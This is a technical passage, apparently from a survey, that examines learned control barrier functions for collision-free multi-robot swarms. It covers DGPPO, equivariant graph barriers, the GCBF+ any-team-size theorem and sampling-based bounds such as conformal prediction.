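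A random policy can satisfy the condition on average even if some of its controls violate it. Suppose a policy has ten equally likely controls in some state, nine of which satisfy the condition with 0.1 to spare while the tenth misses it by 0.5. The average margin is 0.04, so the condition holds on average although one control in ten violates it. DGPPO instead counts any spare margin as zero before averaging, which gives a penalty of 0.05 here. Spare margin then can't offset violations, so the penalty is zero only if the policy satisfies the condition with probability one. When Zhang and colleagues tried the plain average on a box-pushing task, the policy was unsafe.

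"With probability one" refers to the states the policy visits. A crowd that never forms when the policy runs has probability zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty. A penalty of zero may also be impossible to reach, because only hard braking satisfies the condition near the border of the safe region, and a policy that gives every allowed control some probability will sometimes brake too little.

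The proof about the smallest clearance requires a deterministic policy. DGPPO therefore simulates the team twice, once with controls sampled from the policy to improve it, and once with the most likely control at each step to learn h. Learning h from the sampled runs instead made both safety and task performance worse.

### Task costs in place of a nominal controller

DGPPO's policy minimises a cost summed over the whole run, such as the distance to the goal. For each sampled step, the update lowers the task cost if the control satisfied the barrier condition and otherwise reduces the violation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of update do not interfere when the policy has separate parameters for different states. A neural network shares its parameters across states, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this assumption. In practice, they double the weight on violations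 halfway through training and again three quarters of the way through.

Minimising a long-term cost can prevent some deadlocks. In one scenario with a large obstacle in front of the goal, a GCBF+ robot stopped behind the obstacle because stopping was the safe control closest to the nominal one at that moment, while the DGPPO robot drove around the obstacle.

The main experiments cover seven tasks in three simulators, with three robots each. The tasks include driving to goals, forming a line, pushing a box and turning a heavy bar. The baselines were reinforcement learning methods that add a collision penalty to the task cost, with a fixed, scheduled or adaptive weight. DGPPO had the lowest cost among the methods with a safety rate near 100%. It used the same settings for every task, whereas the best penalty weight for the baselines varied by task. The pattern was the same when Zhang and colleagues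 tried five and seven robots on the line task. Using the current clearance as h lowered the safety rate by about 15% on a box-pushing task; this choice has the same defect as d − 2r in the worked example.

Zhang and colleagues trained DGPPO on eight robots, then tested it on teams of up to 512, enlarging the arena to keep the density constant. The safety rate was 1.000 for eight robots, 0.992 for 16, and between 0.982 and 0.987 for teams of 32 to 512. At 512 robots, a rate of 0.985 means about eight robots collide per run. They say that DGPPO cannot be deployed at much higher densities than it was trained on.

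DGPPO's certificate is trained but not verified. Nobody has bounded the network's error, and Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to make the certificate's condition hold at all states through learning.

### Can an added correction enforce the condition?

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, keep the task policy and the safety mechanism separate. They first train a task policy with a multi-agent version of PPO and then freeze it. A graph network adds a correction to its output:

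u = u_ref + λ · u_corr,

where u_ref is the frozen policy's control and λ is a fixed scale. The same network also outputs h. The loss is similar to that of GCBF+, with the sum u imitating the solution of a CBF-QP.

The additive form can produce any control u if the network can output the correction (u − u_ref)/λ. In the head-on example, each robot has to brake at 0.66 m/s². If the reference policy would coast and λ is 0.5, the correction has to be 1.32. With the network's output capped at 1, the robot would brake at only 0.5 m/s². Without a cap, the sum of the reference control and the scaled correction may exceed what the motors can deliver.

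But even when a correction could satisfy the barrier condition, the controller may not apply it. Deng and colleagues' network only estimates the solution of the CBF-QP, and the controller does not test the condition before the robot moves. If both robots brake at 0.60 m/s² instead of 0.66, dh/dt is about 0.12 too low to satisfy the condition. No later step corrects this shortfall, whereas the older GCBF included a run-time correction.

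The results fit this reading better than the paper's claim of "zero-violation" safety. Deng and colleagues tested their method on a simulated task in which N robots spread out to cover N landmarks, but do not report N. Their method had a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31.2% for the task policy alone. MACPO, a reinforcement learning method with constraints but no barrier, had a lower violation rate of 2.3%, but its robots covered only 73% of the landmarks, compared with 83% for Deng and colleagues' method. The violation rates are hard to interpret. The paper defines the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks covered, which would be 17% for their method, so the published figures must follow another definition.

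The correction does reduce violations a great deal at little cost to the task. The certificate behind it, however, is only trained.

### What a rotated pair no longer has to teach

Neither of these methods changes what the network has to learn about geometry. Suppose robot A senses robot B 0.5 m to the east, approaching at 1.0 m/s. The relative position is (0.5, 0) and the relative velocity is (−1, 0). Rotating the scene by 90 degrees, so that B approaches from the north, changes these to (0, 0.5) and (0, −1), which are a new input to an ordinary network. The hand-written barrier depends only on distance and closing speed, so it is about 0.26 in both scenes. When the barrier is learned, the network has to learn from samples that the two values should be equal, and that a robot that brakes westwards in the first scene should brake southwards in the second.

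Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, build rotational symmetry into the networks. The network first expresses the neighbours' states in a frame of reference that turns with the robot, so rotated copies of a scene look identical. It computes the barrier value h and the control in that frame, then rotates the control back. The barrier is *invariant*, meaning its value does not change when the scene rotates, and the policy is *equivariant*, meaning its output rotates with the scene. A training sample of a robot approaching from the east therefore also trains the network for approaches from every other direction.

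GCBF and GCBF+ use relative positions, so shifting the whole scene already left their outputs unchanged. The main addition is rotational symmetry. For drones, this applies only to rotation about the vertical axis, because gravity distinguishes up from down and two drones flying one above the other are in a different physical situation from two flying side by side.

Bousias and colleagues prove that if an invariant h satisfies the barrier condition in one state, it also does so in every rotated copy of that state, with the controls rotated too. They also argue that requiring invariance loses no generality, because averaging any valid barrier over all rotations gives an invariant one. The averaging works for the linear α they use, provided that the set h ≥ 0 is symmetric. The dynamics and motor limits must have the same symmetry. For example, a robot that can accelerate by up to 1 along each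 of two fixed axes can brake at 1.41 on the diagonal, so its best response to an oncoming robot depends on the direction of approach.

Training used eight simulated quadrotors and five obstacles in a cube of side 2. Tests used up to 512 quadrotors in a cube of side 4, with 50 runs per team size. The test cube is as dense as the training cube at 64 robots and eight times as dense at 512. The table shows safety rates from the tests without obstacles. EGCBF and EGCBF+ are the symmetric versions of GCBF and GCBF+, and all four run without a run-time correction.

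| Method | Rotation built in | Control to imitate | 64 robots | 512 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCBF | no | nominal | 87.7% | 31.6% |
| EGCBF | yes | nominal | 88.4% | 33.1% |
| GCBF+ | no | CBF-QP | 96.5% | 77.8% |
| EGCBF+ | yes | CBF-QP | 98.8% | about 90% |

At 512 robots, symmetry raises the safety rate by about 12 points when the policy imitates the CBF-QP, but by only 1.5 points when it imitates the nominal controller. Switching the target from the nominal controller to the CBF-QP has a much larger effect, about 46 points even without symmetry. Symmetry does not always help, however. At 64 robots, 83.4% of the EGCBF robots reached their goal without a collision, compared with 87.5% for plain GCBF. Bousias and colleagues compared the learned methods with hand-written CBF-QPs only up to 16 robots, because simulating larger teams took more time and memory than their single machine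 allowed.

Rotation creates no new kinds of neighbourhood. If no robot had twelve others around it in the training runs, none does in the rotated copies. At eight times the training density, about one robot in ten still collides. A network with built-in symmetry that violates the barrier condition in one scene also violates it in every rotated version of that scene.

The symmetry of h and of the policy is exact because it follows from how the networks process their inputs. However, h is again only trained to satisfy the barrier condition, using the usual penalties, and Bousias and colleagues call it a "candidate". The symmetry would make a future proof easier, since the proof could cover only one orientation of each neighbourhood.

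### Tasks with an order and deadlines

So far each robot has had one goal or a cost function to minimise. *Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements on how a system changes over time, such as "reach A in the first third of the run, B in the second and C in the last". Each formula gives a run a numerical score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula. For "reach A", the score is the greatest depth the robot reaches inside region A. When several requirements must all hold, the overall score is the lowest of the individual scores. A robot that gets 0.4 inside A and 0.3 inside B but misses C by 0.1 scores −0.1.

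An exact planner can search for routes with a positive score using mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method that allows yes-or-no variables. The search quickly becomes too slow when it has to include collision avoidance. With five robots, one such planner took 211 seconds with one waypoint per robot and had not finished after 50 minutes with two. In *Scaling Safe Multi-Agent Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) add a learned planner to an already trained GCBF+ policy and leave collision avoidance to the policy.

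The planner uses a graph network to choose each robot's first waypoint based on the robots' starting positions, and a small second network to compute the step to each later waypoint in turn. The loss rewards a high score for the waypoints and penalises the distance between them and the places the robots reach under GCBF+. If two planned routes cross and GCBF+ pushes the robots aside, this distance grows, so training moves the planner towards routes the robots can follow.

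Eappen and colleagues compared it with an exact planner that ignores collisions, using the same GCBF+ controller to execute both kinds of plan. The exact planner computed either a separate route for each robot or one route for all. The table shows success rates for 32 simulated Dubins cars, which can drive only in the direction they face.

| Task | Learned planner | Separate exact routes | One shared exact route |
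|---|---|---|---|
| Both goals in one of two rooms | 85.1% | 18.1% | 83.2% |
| Three goals in any order | 81.8% | 53.8% | 54.9% |
| Repeated patrol of three goals | 97.6% | 38.8% | 26.4% |
| Three goals in a fixed order | 61.9% | 59.4% | 63.2% |

The learned planner took about 0.03 seconds per plan, while planning separate routes took 14 to 112 seconds. But its routes are longer, and on two of the four tasks a single shared route did about as well. Small differences probably mean little, since the paper reports 85.6% for the learned planner on the patrol in its main results but 97.6% elsewhere. The graph network helps most when the order of goals matters. Without it, success fell to 49.6% on the fixed-order task but rose to 89.4% on the any-order task.

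In the main results for the two-room task, 92.5% of the robots avoided collisions when following the learned plans, but only 20% did when following the separate exact routes, although both used the same GCBF+ policy for collision avoidance. A verified certificate that covered every goal position would prevent collisions on either set of routes. With double integrators and no obstacles, no robot collided under any of the planners tested, so the failures depend on the dynamics as well as on the plan.

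Changing waypoints also creates a gap in the safety argument. The goal is a node in the GCBF+ graph, so a new waypoint can make h jump even though no robot has moved. The barrier condition does not limit this jump, so a proof would have to show that h is still non-negative after every change of waypoint.

Eappen and colleagues also exclude from their safety rates any collisions a robot has after completing its plan, because robots that have finished crowd around the last goal. With real drones, they had each drone land when it completed its plan.

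A finished plan would be easy to check against the task formula, because computing the score takes only arithmetic on the waypoints. That check would not cover collisions. To avoid them, the method relies entirely on GCBF+'s certificate, which is trained but unverified.

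## The theorem that one barrier covers any number of robots

None of the learned certificates described so far has been verified. But if training did produce a network that met the barrier condition at every state, that one network would keep a swarm of any size free of collisions, according to a theorem in the GCBF+ paper. The theorem extends a result from 2021, and most of the difficulty in both comes from changes in a robot's neighbours.

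### One condition per robot

In Proposition 1 of Qin and colleagues, every robot i has its own barrier h_i, which depends on the robot's state and on the neighbours it observes. If every h_i is non-negative at the start and satisfies the barrier conditions, every h_i stays non-negative and no robot ever collides. The proof treats one robot at a time. Each h_i is a single number that changes over time, and the barrier condition keeps it from falling below zero, as it would for a lone robot. The neighbours matter only because their motion affects dh_i/dt. No central controller is necessary. Robots A and B cannot collide, because a collision would make both h_A and h_B negative.

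Qin and colleagues also prove this a second way, by taking the lowest of all the h_i as one barrier for the whole team. At any moment, the robot with the lowest value satisfies its own barrier condition, so the team barrier satisfies the condition too.

Both proofs use dh_i/dt, which may not exist when the list of neighbours changes. Qin and colleagues note in a remark that it exists at almost every moment, and that a *generalized gradient* can replace it at the others. At a kink where the slope changes from −1 to 2, for instance, the generalized gradient is the whole range from −1 to 2, and a proof can require the barrier condition to hold for every slope in that range. They rely on a 2017 theorem about non-smooth barriers by Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt.

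Generalized gradients work for kinks, such as those max pooling produces when one neighbour's number overtakes another's, but not for jumps. Suppose h stays at 0.05 until a new robot comes into range, and is −0.01 from then on. Its derivative is zero at every moment except the jump, so the barrier condition holds at almost every moment when h ≥ 0, yet h still becomes negative. The 2021 encoder can produce such jumps, because a robot that appears at the edge of the sensing range may immediately have the largest number in some position.

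A barrier that can jump needs a separate condition on the jumps. *Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a barrier with a built-in switch and requires the barrier's value to decrease strictly at every switch. In the sign convention used here, h would have to increase. Proposition 1 has no such condition, so it covers the 2021 network only if h never jumps below zero when a neighbour arrives or leaves.

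### Why the 2023 theorem covered only one team size

Zhang and colleagues proved a similar theorem for graph barriers in 2023, but only for a fixed number of robots N. A graph network accepts any number of neighbours, but a function in a theorem needs a fixed list of inputs. They therefore defined h on a list with one slot for each of the N robots and each laser ray, and filled the slots for anything out of range with constants. With 32 rays, the list has 40 slots for eight robots and 1,056 for 1,024 robots. The same network computes h in both cases, but these are mathematically two different functions, so a proof about one does not cover the other.

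Another weakness of the 2023 theorem is that it assumes h is positive in every collision-free state, so that it can cover every start without a collision. No barrier function satisfies this assumption for robots that need space to brake, for the same reason that the GCBF labels conflicted with the barrier condition.

### The GCBF+ definition

GCBF+ uses geometry to fix the number of slots in the function h. Only a limited number of non-overlapping robots fit within the sensing radius R. Let M − 1 be the largest number of neighbours, counting obstacle points, that a robot can have without a collision. Then h has M slots, one for the robot itself and the rest for its neighbours, and constants fill the empty slots. M depends on R, the robots' radius r and the number of laser rays, but not on the size of the team.

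Zhang and colleagues call a continuously differentiable function h a GCBF if there are a strictly increasing α with α(0) = 0 and a control policy such that

1. dh_i/dt + α(h_i) ≥ 0 for every robot i, in every state of every team with N ≥ M robots, when all robots follow the policy,
2. h has zero slope with respect to the state of any neighbour at distance R,
3. leaving out the neighbours at distance R does not change the value of h.

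Theorem 1 adds the assumption that the state is collision-free whenever every robot has h ≥ 0. Under this assumption, if every robot starts with h ≥ 0 and the controls satisfy the inequality and vary continuously with the state, no robot ever collides, for any N.

The definition covers only teams with at least M robots, but the theorem is stated for every N. To extend the result to a smaller team, one can add imaginary robots that are out of range of every other robot. They change neither h nor the controls of the real robots, so the inequality for the larger team also holds for the smaller one.

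### How the proof works

Robots move continuously, so a robot can join or leave the neighbourhood of robot i only by crossing the circle of radius R around robot i, unless the neighbour list is full and a closer robot displaces the farthest one. Displacement would require more than M − 1 neighbours in range, and by the definition of M there would already be a collision.

At the moment of crossing, condition 3 makes h_i the same with and without the other robot, so h_i does not jump. Condition 2 means the other robot's motion adds nothing to dh_i/dt, and the terms for the remaining neighbours are unchanged. dh_i/dt therefore stays continuous when neighbours enter or leave. Zhang and colleagues' proof sets dh_i/dt to zero on both sides of the change. This is wrong in general because the remaining neighbours keep moving, but the error does not affect this step, which only needs dh_i/dt to be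 equal on both sides.

It remains to show that h_i cannot become negative. Suppose it were negative at some time, and consider the last moment before then when it was zero. After that moment h_i is negative, so α(h_i) is also negative and the barrier condition requires h_i to rise. But h_i cannot become negative by rising from zero. The same argument applies to every robot, so the team stays in the set where all the h_i are non-negative, which contains no collisions.

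Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion by applying a standard lemma to each interval between changes of neighbours. Their version works only if there are finitely many changes in any finite time. A footnote justifies this by the smoothness of the controls, which is not quite enough, since even a smooth path can cross a circle infinitely often within a second. *Rigidity-Aware Formation Tracking under Sensing Range Constraints* (2026) has a stronger argument for a related problem, in which speeds are limited and a distance has to change by a certain margin before a neighbour's status can change. This guarantees a minimum time between changes, which would be 10 milliseconds with a margin of 1 cm and a relative speed of 1 m/s. GCBF+ doesn't need such a margin, because the argument from the last zero works however often the neighbours change, as long as the slope of h_i stays continuous.

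None of these steps depends on the team size N. For example, a thousand robots on the other side of the arena would add no term to dh_i/dt.

### The inequality has to hold at every state

Condition 1 must hold in every state, including those in which robots overlap. Barrier theorems usually require the inequality to hold only where h ≥ 0, as in *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (2026). The system must also start in the set where h ≥ 0, and its motion must be defined for all time.

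This version also assumes that the gradient of h is not zero on the border. Without that assumption, the inequality on h ≥ 0 would not be enough. For example, take a point moving to the right at speed 1, with h = −x³ and α(h) = 3h^(2/3) for h ≥ 0. The inequality holds for every x ≤ 0 because dh/dt + α(h) is zero there, but the point passes x = 0 and h becomes negative. The GCBF+ definition excludes this case because the inequality fails as soon as x is positive. Someone checking a GCBF could therefore leave out most collision states and check only the states with h ≥ 0, plus either a thin strip beyond the border or the gradient on the border.

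Even this reduced set is far larger than the set sampled in training. GCBF+ is trained with eight robots, so no robot has more than seven others around it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues put 1,024 double integrators in a square of side 8, where each robot started with about twelve others in range on average.

Qin and colleagues attribute their method's remaining collisions mainly to states where the conditions fail, even though the conditions hold on all the training samples. Zhang and colleagues say that formally verifying that their trained networks always keep the system safe is "difficult, if not impossible". Attempts to check such conditions exhaustively by computer began with single robots.

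### Every robot has to follow the policy

The inequality for robot A includes the controls of its neighbours, so A cannot satisfy it alone. In the head-on example with a closing speed of 1.0 m/s, each robot has to brake at 0.66 m/s². If B keeps its speed constant, A would have to brake at 1.32 m/s², but its motors allow only 1 m/s², so the inequality fails for A even when it brakes as hard as it can.

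The theorem covers any controls that together satisfy all the inequalities, so the robots do not strictly need identical software. But a robot's controls cannot be judged on their own, because whether they satisfy the inequalities depends on what its neighbours do at the same moment. This is why all GCBF+ robots run the policy used in training. If one fails and drifts, the theorem no longer covers the robots around it.

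Like the proof for hand-written barriers, the theorem assumes continuous time. The simulations update the controls every 0.03 seconds, so h can fall below zero between updates even if the inequality holds at each one.

### The start has to be inside the certified set

Theorem 1 applies to a run only if every robot has h ≥ 0 at the start. Zhang and colleagues draw the starting positions in their simulations uniformly at random and do not report checking this condition. At a density of 1,024 robots in a square of side 8, about 40% of robots placed independently would overlap another one, so the simulator presumably rejects starts with overlaps. But a start without overlaps can still have h < 0 for some robots.

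Checking that every robot starts with h ≥ 0 would take only one evaluation of the barrier network per robot. It would also help explain collisions in the tests. If any robot started with h < 0, the theorem did not apply to that run. If every robot started with h ≥ 0 and a collision still occurred, one of the other assumptions must have failed, most likely the inequality.

Larger teams are less likely to pass this check. Suppose each robot has a 99.9% chance of starting with h ≥ 0, independently of the others. The chance that every robot passes is then 99.2% for a team of eight, but 36% for a team of 1,024. So although the theorem applies to every N, the share of random starts it covers can shrink quickly as N grows.

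The size of the certified set also depends on the density of the robots. If 1,024 robots are spread evenly over the square, neighbours are about 0.27 m apart, and the hand-written pairwise barrier lets them approach each other at up to 0.82 m/s. With 4,096 robots, the spacing is 0.13 m and the limit is 0.37 m/s. The limit falls towards zero as the spacing shrinks towards 0.1 m, and the certified set then contains hardly any states in which the robots move relative to one another.

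In an open plane, the set is not empty. If robots are parked at their goals and the policy keeps them there, dh/dt is zero, so the barrier condition requires α(h) ≥ 0, which means h ≥ 0. The constant function h = −1, which satisfies the 2021 barrier condition vacuously, fails here because the GCBF+ inequality also applies where h is negative. But in a crowded arena, there may be no arrangement in which the policy keeps every robot still, and then this argument does not show that the set is nonempty.

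The sensing radius R also limits the safe set. A robot that appears at distance R doesn't change h, so h must already be low enough for the worst possible arrival. With the 0.5 m sensing radius used in the DGPPO simulations, two robots approaching head-on can stop in time only if neither exceeds 0.63 m/s. If both could go faster and still have h ≥ 0 while alone, they would come into range with h ≥ 0 and then collide. A valid GCBF must therefore be negative for a robot above this speed even when nothing is in range, unless the robots cannot go that fast. Zhang and colleagues assume that R is large enough for a robot to stay safe once it observes an obstacle.

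### Attention weights never reach zero

Conditions 2 and 3 require a neighbour's influence to vanish at distance R. Zhang and colleagues show that this holds if h is computed from a weighted sum of messages and each weight and its slope are exactly zero at distance R and beyond. They say that graph attention has this form, but the exponentials in a softmax are always positive, so a neighbour's weight can be tiny but never zero.

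Their evidence that the conditions hold in practice is the plot of weights from simulated runs, which fall towards zero near R. The plot suggests that large jumps in h are unlikely in neighbourhoods like those in the runs, but it cannot establish conditions 2 and 3, which must hold exactly and in every neighbourhood. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious in the 2023 paper, where they wrote only that weights at the edge of the range are close to zero and that h does not change significantly when a neighbour leaves.

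Small jumps can be safe because training includes a safety margin. With the published settings, the loss penalises any state where dh/dt is below 0.02 − h. If dh/dt never fell below this limit, h would rise from zero to at least 0.02·(1 − e^(−τ)) in τ seconds. A downward jump of that size every τ seconds would then not push h below zero.

In the crowd of 1,024 robots, with relative speeds of around 0.5 m/s, about eight neighbours would enter a robot's range every second and about eight would leave. With 16 evenly spaced changes per second, h could tolerate a drop of about 0.0012 at each one. A theorem that replaced conditions 2 and 3 with this tolerance would suit the trained network better, but someone would have to prove a bound on the jumps in h.

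It would be simpler to change the network by multiplying each exp(score) by (1 − d²/R²)² before dividing by the sum, where d is the distance to the neighbour and R is the sensing radius. This factor is 1 at distance zero and 0.56 at half the sensing radius, and both its value and its slope are zero at R. The goal node would keep a factor of 1, so the sum could never be zero. Neighbours would then satisfy conditions 2 and 3 regardless of training.

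This would not fix a similar problem with obstacles. The proof assumes that nodes move continuously, which is true of robots but not of the points where laser rays hit a surface. When a robot drives past the corner of a box, a ray that was hitting the box 0.2 m away may suddenly hit a wall at 0.45 m, or nothing. The point on the box then disappears from the graph well inside the sensing radius, where its weight can be large. Usually a neighbouring ray still hits the box. With 32 rays, the gap between two rays is about 4 cm at a distance of 0.2 m and just under 10 cm at 0.5 m, and the boxes in the two-dimensional tests are at least 10 cm wide. The jump in h may therefore be small, but the proof does not cover it.

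### How large the remaining check would be

Applying the theorem to a trained network requires proving the inequality for every neighbourhood that can occur with h ≥ 0. In the GCBF+ experiments, R is 0.5 and robots collide when their centres are less than 0.1 apart. A hexagonal grid with a spacing of 0.1 fits 91 robots in a disc of radius 0.5, including one at the centre and six exactly on the edge. Less regular arrangements may fit a few more. A double integrator in the plane has four state variables, so the 90 neighbours have 360 relative coordinates.

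These determine h, but dh/dt also depends on the neighbours' controls. Each neighbour's control depends on its own neighbourhood, which can extend another 0.5 beyond the first robot's, so the inequality for one robot involves every robot within 2R. In the same grid, that disc contains 367 robots, about four times as many as the disc of radius R, and the 366 others have 1,464 relative coordinates. The trained networks also take each robot's goal as an input. This adds two coordinates per robot, for a total of about 2,200, not counting any obstacle points.

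The numbers are even higher for drones. The densest regular packing fits roughly 700 robots in a ball of radius R and about 5,900 in one of radius 2R. The detailed Crazyflie model in the experiments has twelve state variables, so the check would involve about 70,000 coordinates.

A real check could be smaller, because the inequality only matters where h is nonnegative. In a tightly packed grid almost any relative motion leads to a collision, so a valid h is negative for most of these states. One could also prove the inequality only for neighbourhoods with at most twelve other robots, which reduces the 360 coordinates to 48. But one would then have to prove that a thirteenth robot never comes into range. The barrier condition does not prevent that, though a planner that limits the density of the swarm might.

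### What the theorem gains

The theorem's main contribution is that these numbers do not depend on N. A barrier over the joint state of 1,024 double integrators in the plane has 4,096 variables, and a proof about it would not cover a team of 1,025. A GCBF needs only one proof for teams of any size. For a small team such as eight robots, which have only 32 state variables in total, a proof for that team alone would be a much smaller problem than a proof for every possible neighbourhood.

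Zhang and colleagues write that the theorem lets certification carry over from a smaller team to a larger one. This is correct if the smaller team is large enough to fill a disc of radius 2R, which takes about 370 robots in the plane. A complete proof for eight robots would not be enough, because no robot in a team of eight has eight neighbours. The theorem alone therefore does not explain why a policy trained on eight robots works for a thousand. The inequality would also have to hold in the denser neighbourhoods that training never sampled.

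The theorem makes failures easier to interpret. If a neighbourhood with h ≥ 0 violates the inequality, the same violation is possible in every larger team, because the additional robots can be far away. A counterexample found in a group of a few dozen robots therefore disproves the certificate for a swarm of thousands.

The theorem is also useful in training, where a jump in h would spoil the estimate of dh/dt. To avoid such jumps, the network needs to meet conditions 2 and 3, and the plotted weights suggest that it nearly does.

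The theorem guarantees that a swarm of any size is safe only if one inequality about a robot and its surroundings holds, along with assumptions about the start, the other robots and the time step. Nobody has proved that inequality for the trained GCBF+ networks, and their softmax weights satisfy conditions 2 and 3 only approximately.

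## What sampled trajectories can prove

Even without a proof that covers every neighbourhood, sampled runs can support the weaker claim that violations are rare. Proposition 3 in the 2021 paper by Qin and colleagues is one such claim, stated as a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on how often something learned from samples fails on new samples.

### The 2021 bound

Qin and colleagues give each trajectory of robot i a score y_i, the smallest value along it of h at starting states, −h at collision states, and dh/dt + α(h) wherever h ≥ 0. If the score is positive, the barrier conditions held for that robot from start to finish. The bound limits ε_i, the probability that a new random trajectory scores zero or less. As long as h does not jump, a robot with a positive score cannot have collided, so its chance of a collision is at most ε_i.

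Suppose training has found a barrier and a policy that score at least γ on each of z independent trajectories per robot. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all N robots satisfy

ε_i ≤ μ · (log³z / γ²) · R² + μ · log(N · log(4b/γ) / δ) / z.

Here μ is a fixed constant, b is the largest possible size of y_i, and δ is the accepted risk that the training sample was misleading. R is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the networks could match random plus and minus signs attached to the z trajectories. If the networks can fit pure noise, R is large and a perfect training score proves little. *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Boffi, Tu and colleagues, 2020) proves nearly the same bound for a single system and shows that R² is at most a constant times k/z for a smooth network with k parameters.

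The number of robots appears only inside the logarithm in the second term, so going from 8 robots to 1,024 raises that logarithm by just 4.9. However, with N = 1,024, the z trajectories of each robot must come from runs with 1,024 robots, so a result for 8 robots does not extend to 1,024.

The bound also assumes that training succeeded on every sampled trajectory, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible for complex systems. They build on a theorem from *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) that allows some samples to fail. One version of the theorem adds 1.01 times the share of training samples that miss the margin to the bound. If 2% of the trajectories missed it, the bound would rise by about two percentage points.

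Independence is easier to arrange, but the trajectories of eight robots in one run are not eight independent samples, because the robots react to each other.

Qin and colleagues do not evaluate the bound or give values for μ or R. Srebro and colleagues say only that their constant is below 100,000. With that value, γ = 0.01 as in the 2021 training, and assuming b = 1, δ = 1% and N = 8, the second term alone exceeds 100% until z reaches about 850,000 trajectories. The first term contains the factor 1/γ² = 10,000 and is probably much larger. The true constant may be far below 100,000, but without a value for it, the proposition shows only how the error shrinks with more data, not how large it is for any trained network.

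### A policy that changes its own data

Qin and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. The bound applies to trajectories from the training distribution, but each policy update changes which states the robots reach.

They answer that training keeps collecting new runs with the current policy until the loss converges. By then the policy hardly changes from one round to the next, so they argue that the remaining shift is "almost negligible" and that the bound applies.

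This is a good reason to train that way, but it is not a proof. Qin and colleagues leave the question of whether the process converges to future work, and they don't bound the remaining shift. If 1% of the final policy's trajectories are of a kind the previous policy never produced, the violation rate can be one percentage point above the bound. That might be acceptable if the bound were 5%, but a large swarm needs far smaller error rates.

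The random policies used in about 5% of the training runs are a minor issue by comparison. If the violation rate over all the data is ε, the rate in the other 95% is at most ε/0.95.

Convergence also applies only to the training scenes. Even if the policy has stopped changing, a thousand drones in a maze produce a different distribution of trajectories from the eight drones used in training.

### From one robot to 1,024

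By the *union bound*, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. To guarantee with this bound that the chance of any violation among 1,024 robots is below 1%, each robot's chance of a violation must be below about 0.001%. The required figure would be almost the same if the violations were independent.

The experiments of Boffi and colleagues show roughly how much data this takes. For a simulated four-legged robot that has to regain its stance after a push, they trained a Lyapunov function, a certificate that proves stability if its value keeps falling along every trajectory. They trained it on 50,000 trajectories and counted violations on 10,000 new ones instead of evaluating their theoretical bound. The median upper limit on the violation rate over 30 repetitions was 1.11% at 99% confidence. When they instead set aside a tenth of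 the 50,000 trajectories for the test, the limit was 1.99%.

A limit of 1.11% per robot adds up to more than 1,100% for 1,024 robots, so it doesn't limit the swarm's probability of a violation. Even if all 10,000 test trajectories had been free of violations, the limit would have been 0.046% per robot, or 47% for the swarm.

### Counting clean runs

It takes far fewer tests to treat a run of the whole swarm as one sample and count the runs with a collision. If a run has collision probability p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with n clean runs at 95% confidence:

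p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 96 sampled runs of the swarm are all free of collisions, the collision probability per run is below about 3.1%, with 95% confidence. If one of the 96 runs had a collision, the limit would be about 4.8%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs. Testing robots one at a time and adding up their risks would take about 307,000 clean trajectories to reach the same 1% limit for 1,024 robots.

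This calculation contains no unknown constant, and it holds regardless of how the policy was trained or how good the barrier network is. But the policy has to be fixed before the test. If engineers try ten policies and report the one with 96 clean runs, the 95% figure no longer applies.

The limit holds only for the swarm size, density, distribution of starting positions, obstacles, run length and simulator used in the test. Suppose each robot has a 0.1% chance of a collision per run, independently of the others. A team of eight would then have a 46% chance of completing 96 runs without a collision. At the same density and risk per robot, a swarm of 1,024 would have a collision in 64% of runs. The risk per robot could also be higher in a denser swarm, and collision-free runs at low density would not reveal that.

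### Calibrating the barrier on new runs

Counting runs gives one number for all starting states. A learned barrier can help separate safer starts from riskier ones, and *conformal prediction* can calibrate the threshold between them. Conformal prediction uses the fact that if 999 old runs and one new run come from the same distribution, the new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) states the general lemma and applies it to planning around agents the planner cannot control.

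For a swarm, the calibration could work as follows:

1. Fix the policy and the barrier network.
2. Simulate 999 runs from random starts, and record the lowest h of any robot at the start of each run.
3. Use this value as the run's score if there was a collision, and minus infinity if there was none.
4. Take the tenth-highest score as the threshold.

Suppose 25 of the 999 runs have a collision and the tenth-highest score is 0.08. A new run scores above 0.08 only if it ranks among the top ten of all 1,000 runs, which has a probability of at most 1%. So the chance that a new run starts with every robot above h = 0.08 and has a collision is at most 1%. If fewer than ten of the 999 runs had a collision, the threshold would be minus infinity and every start would pass.

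The 1% is a limit on the probability that a random start both passes the threshold and ends in a collision. If only a quarter of random starts pass, up to 4% of those could still end in a collision. The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For about one set in twenty, the true probability could be above 1.6%. The procedure does not assume that h is accurate, but if h predicts danger poorly, the threshold will exclude many safe starts.

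*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a learned barrier for three Dubins cars. The system has nine state variables, and two cars count as colliding when they are less than 0.25 m apart. The calibration shifts the border of the set that the network classifies as safe and links the size of the shift to a probability of safety. The factor that limits how fast h may fall is also an input to the network, so engineers can change it without retraining. A larger factor makes the control more aggressive and lets the cars come closer together.

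*CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses conformal prediction to set the margins in the training loss. It samples safe states, unsafe states and states for the barrier condition, and uses validation data to estimate the smallest margin that makes each condition hold with high probability. A smaller margin can allow violations, while a much larger one makes the controller too cautious.

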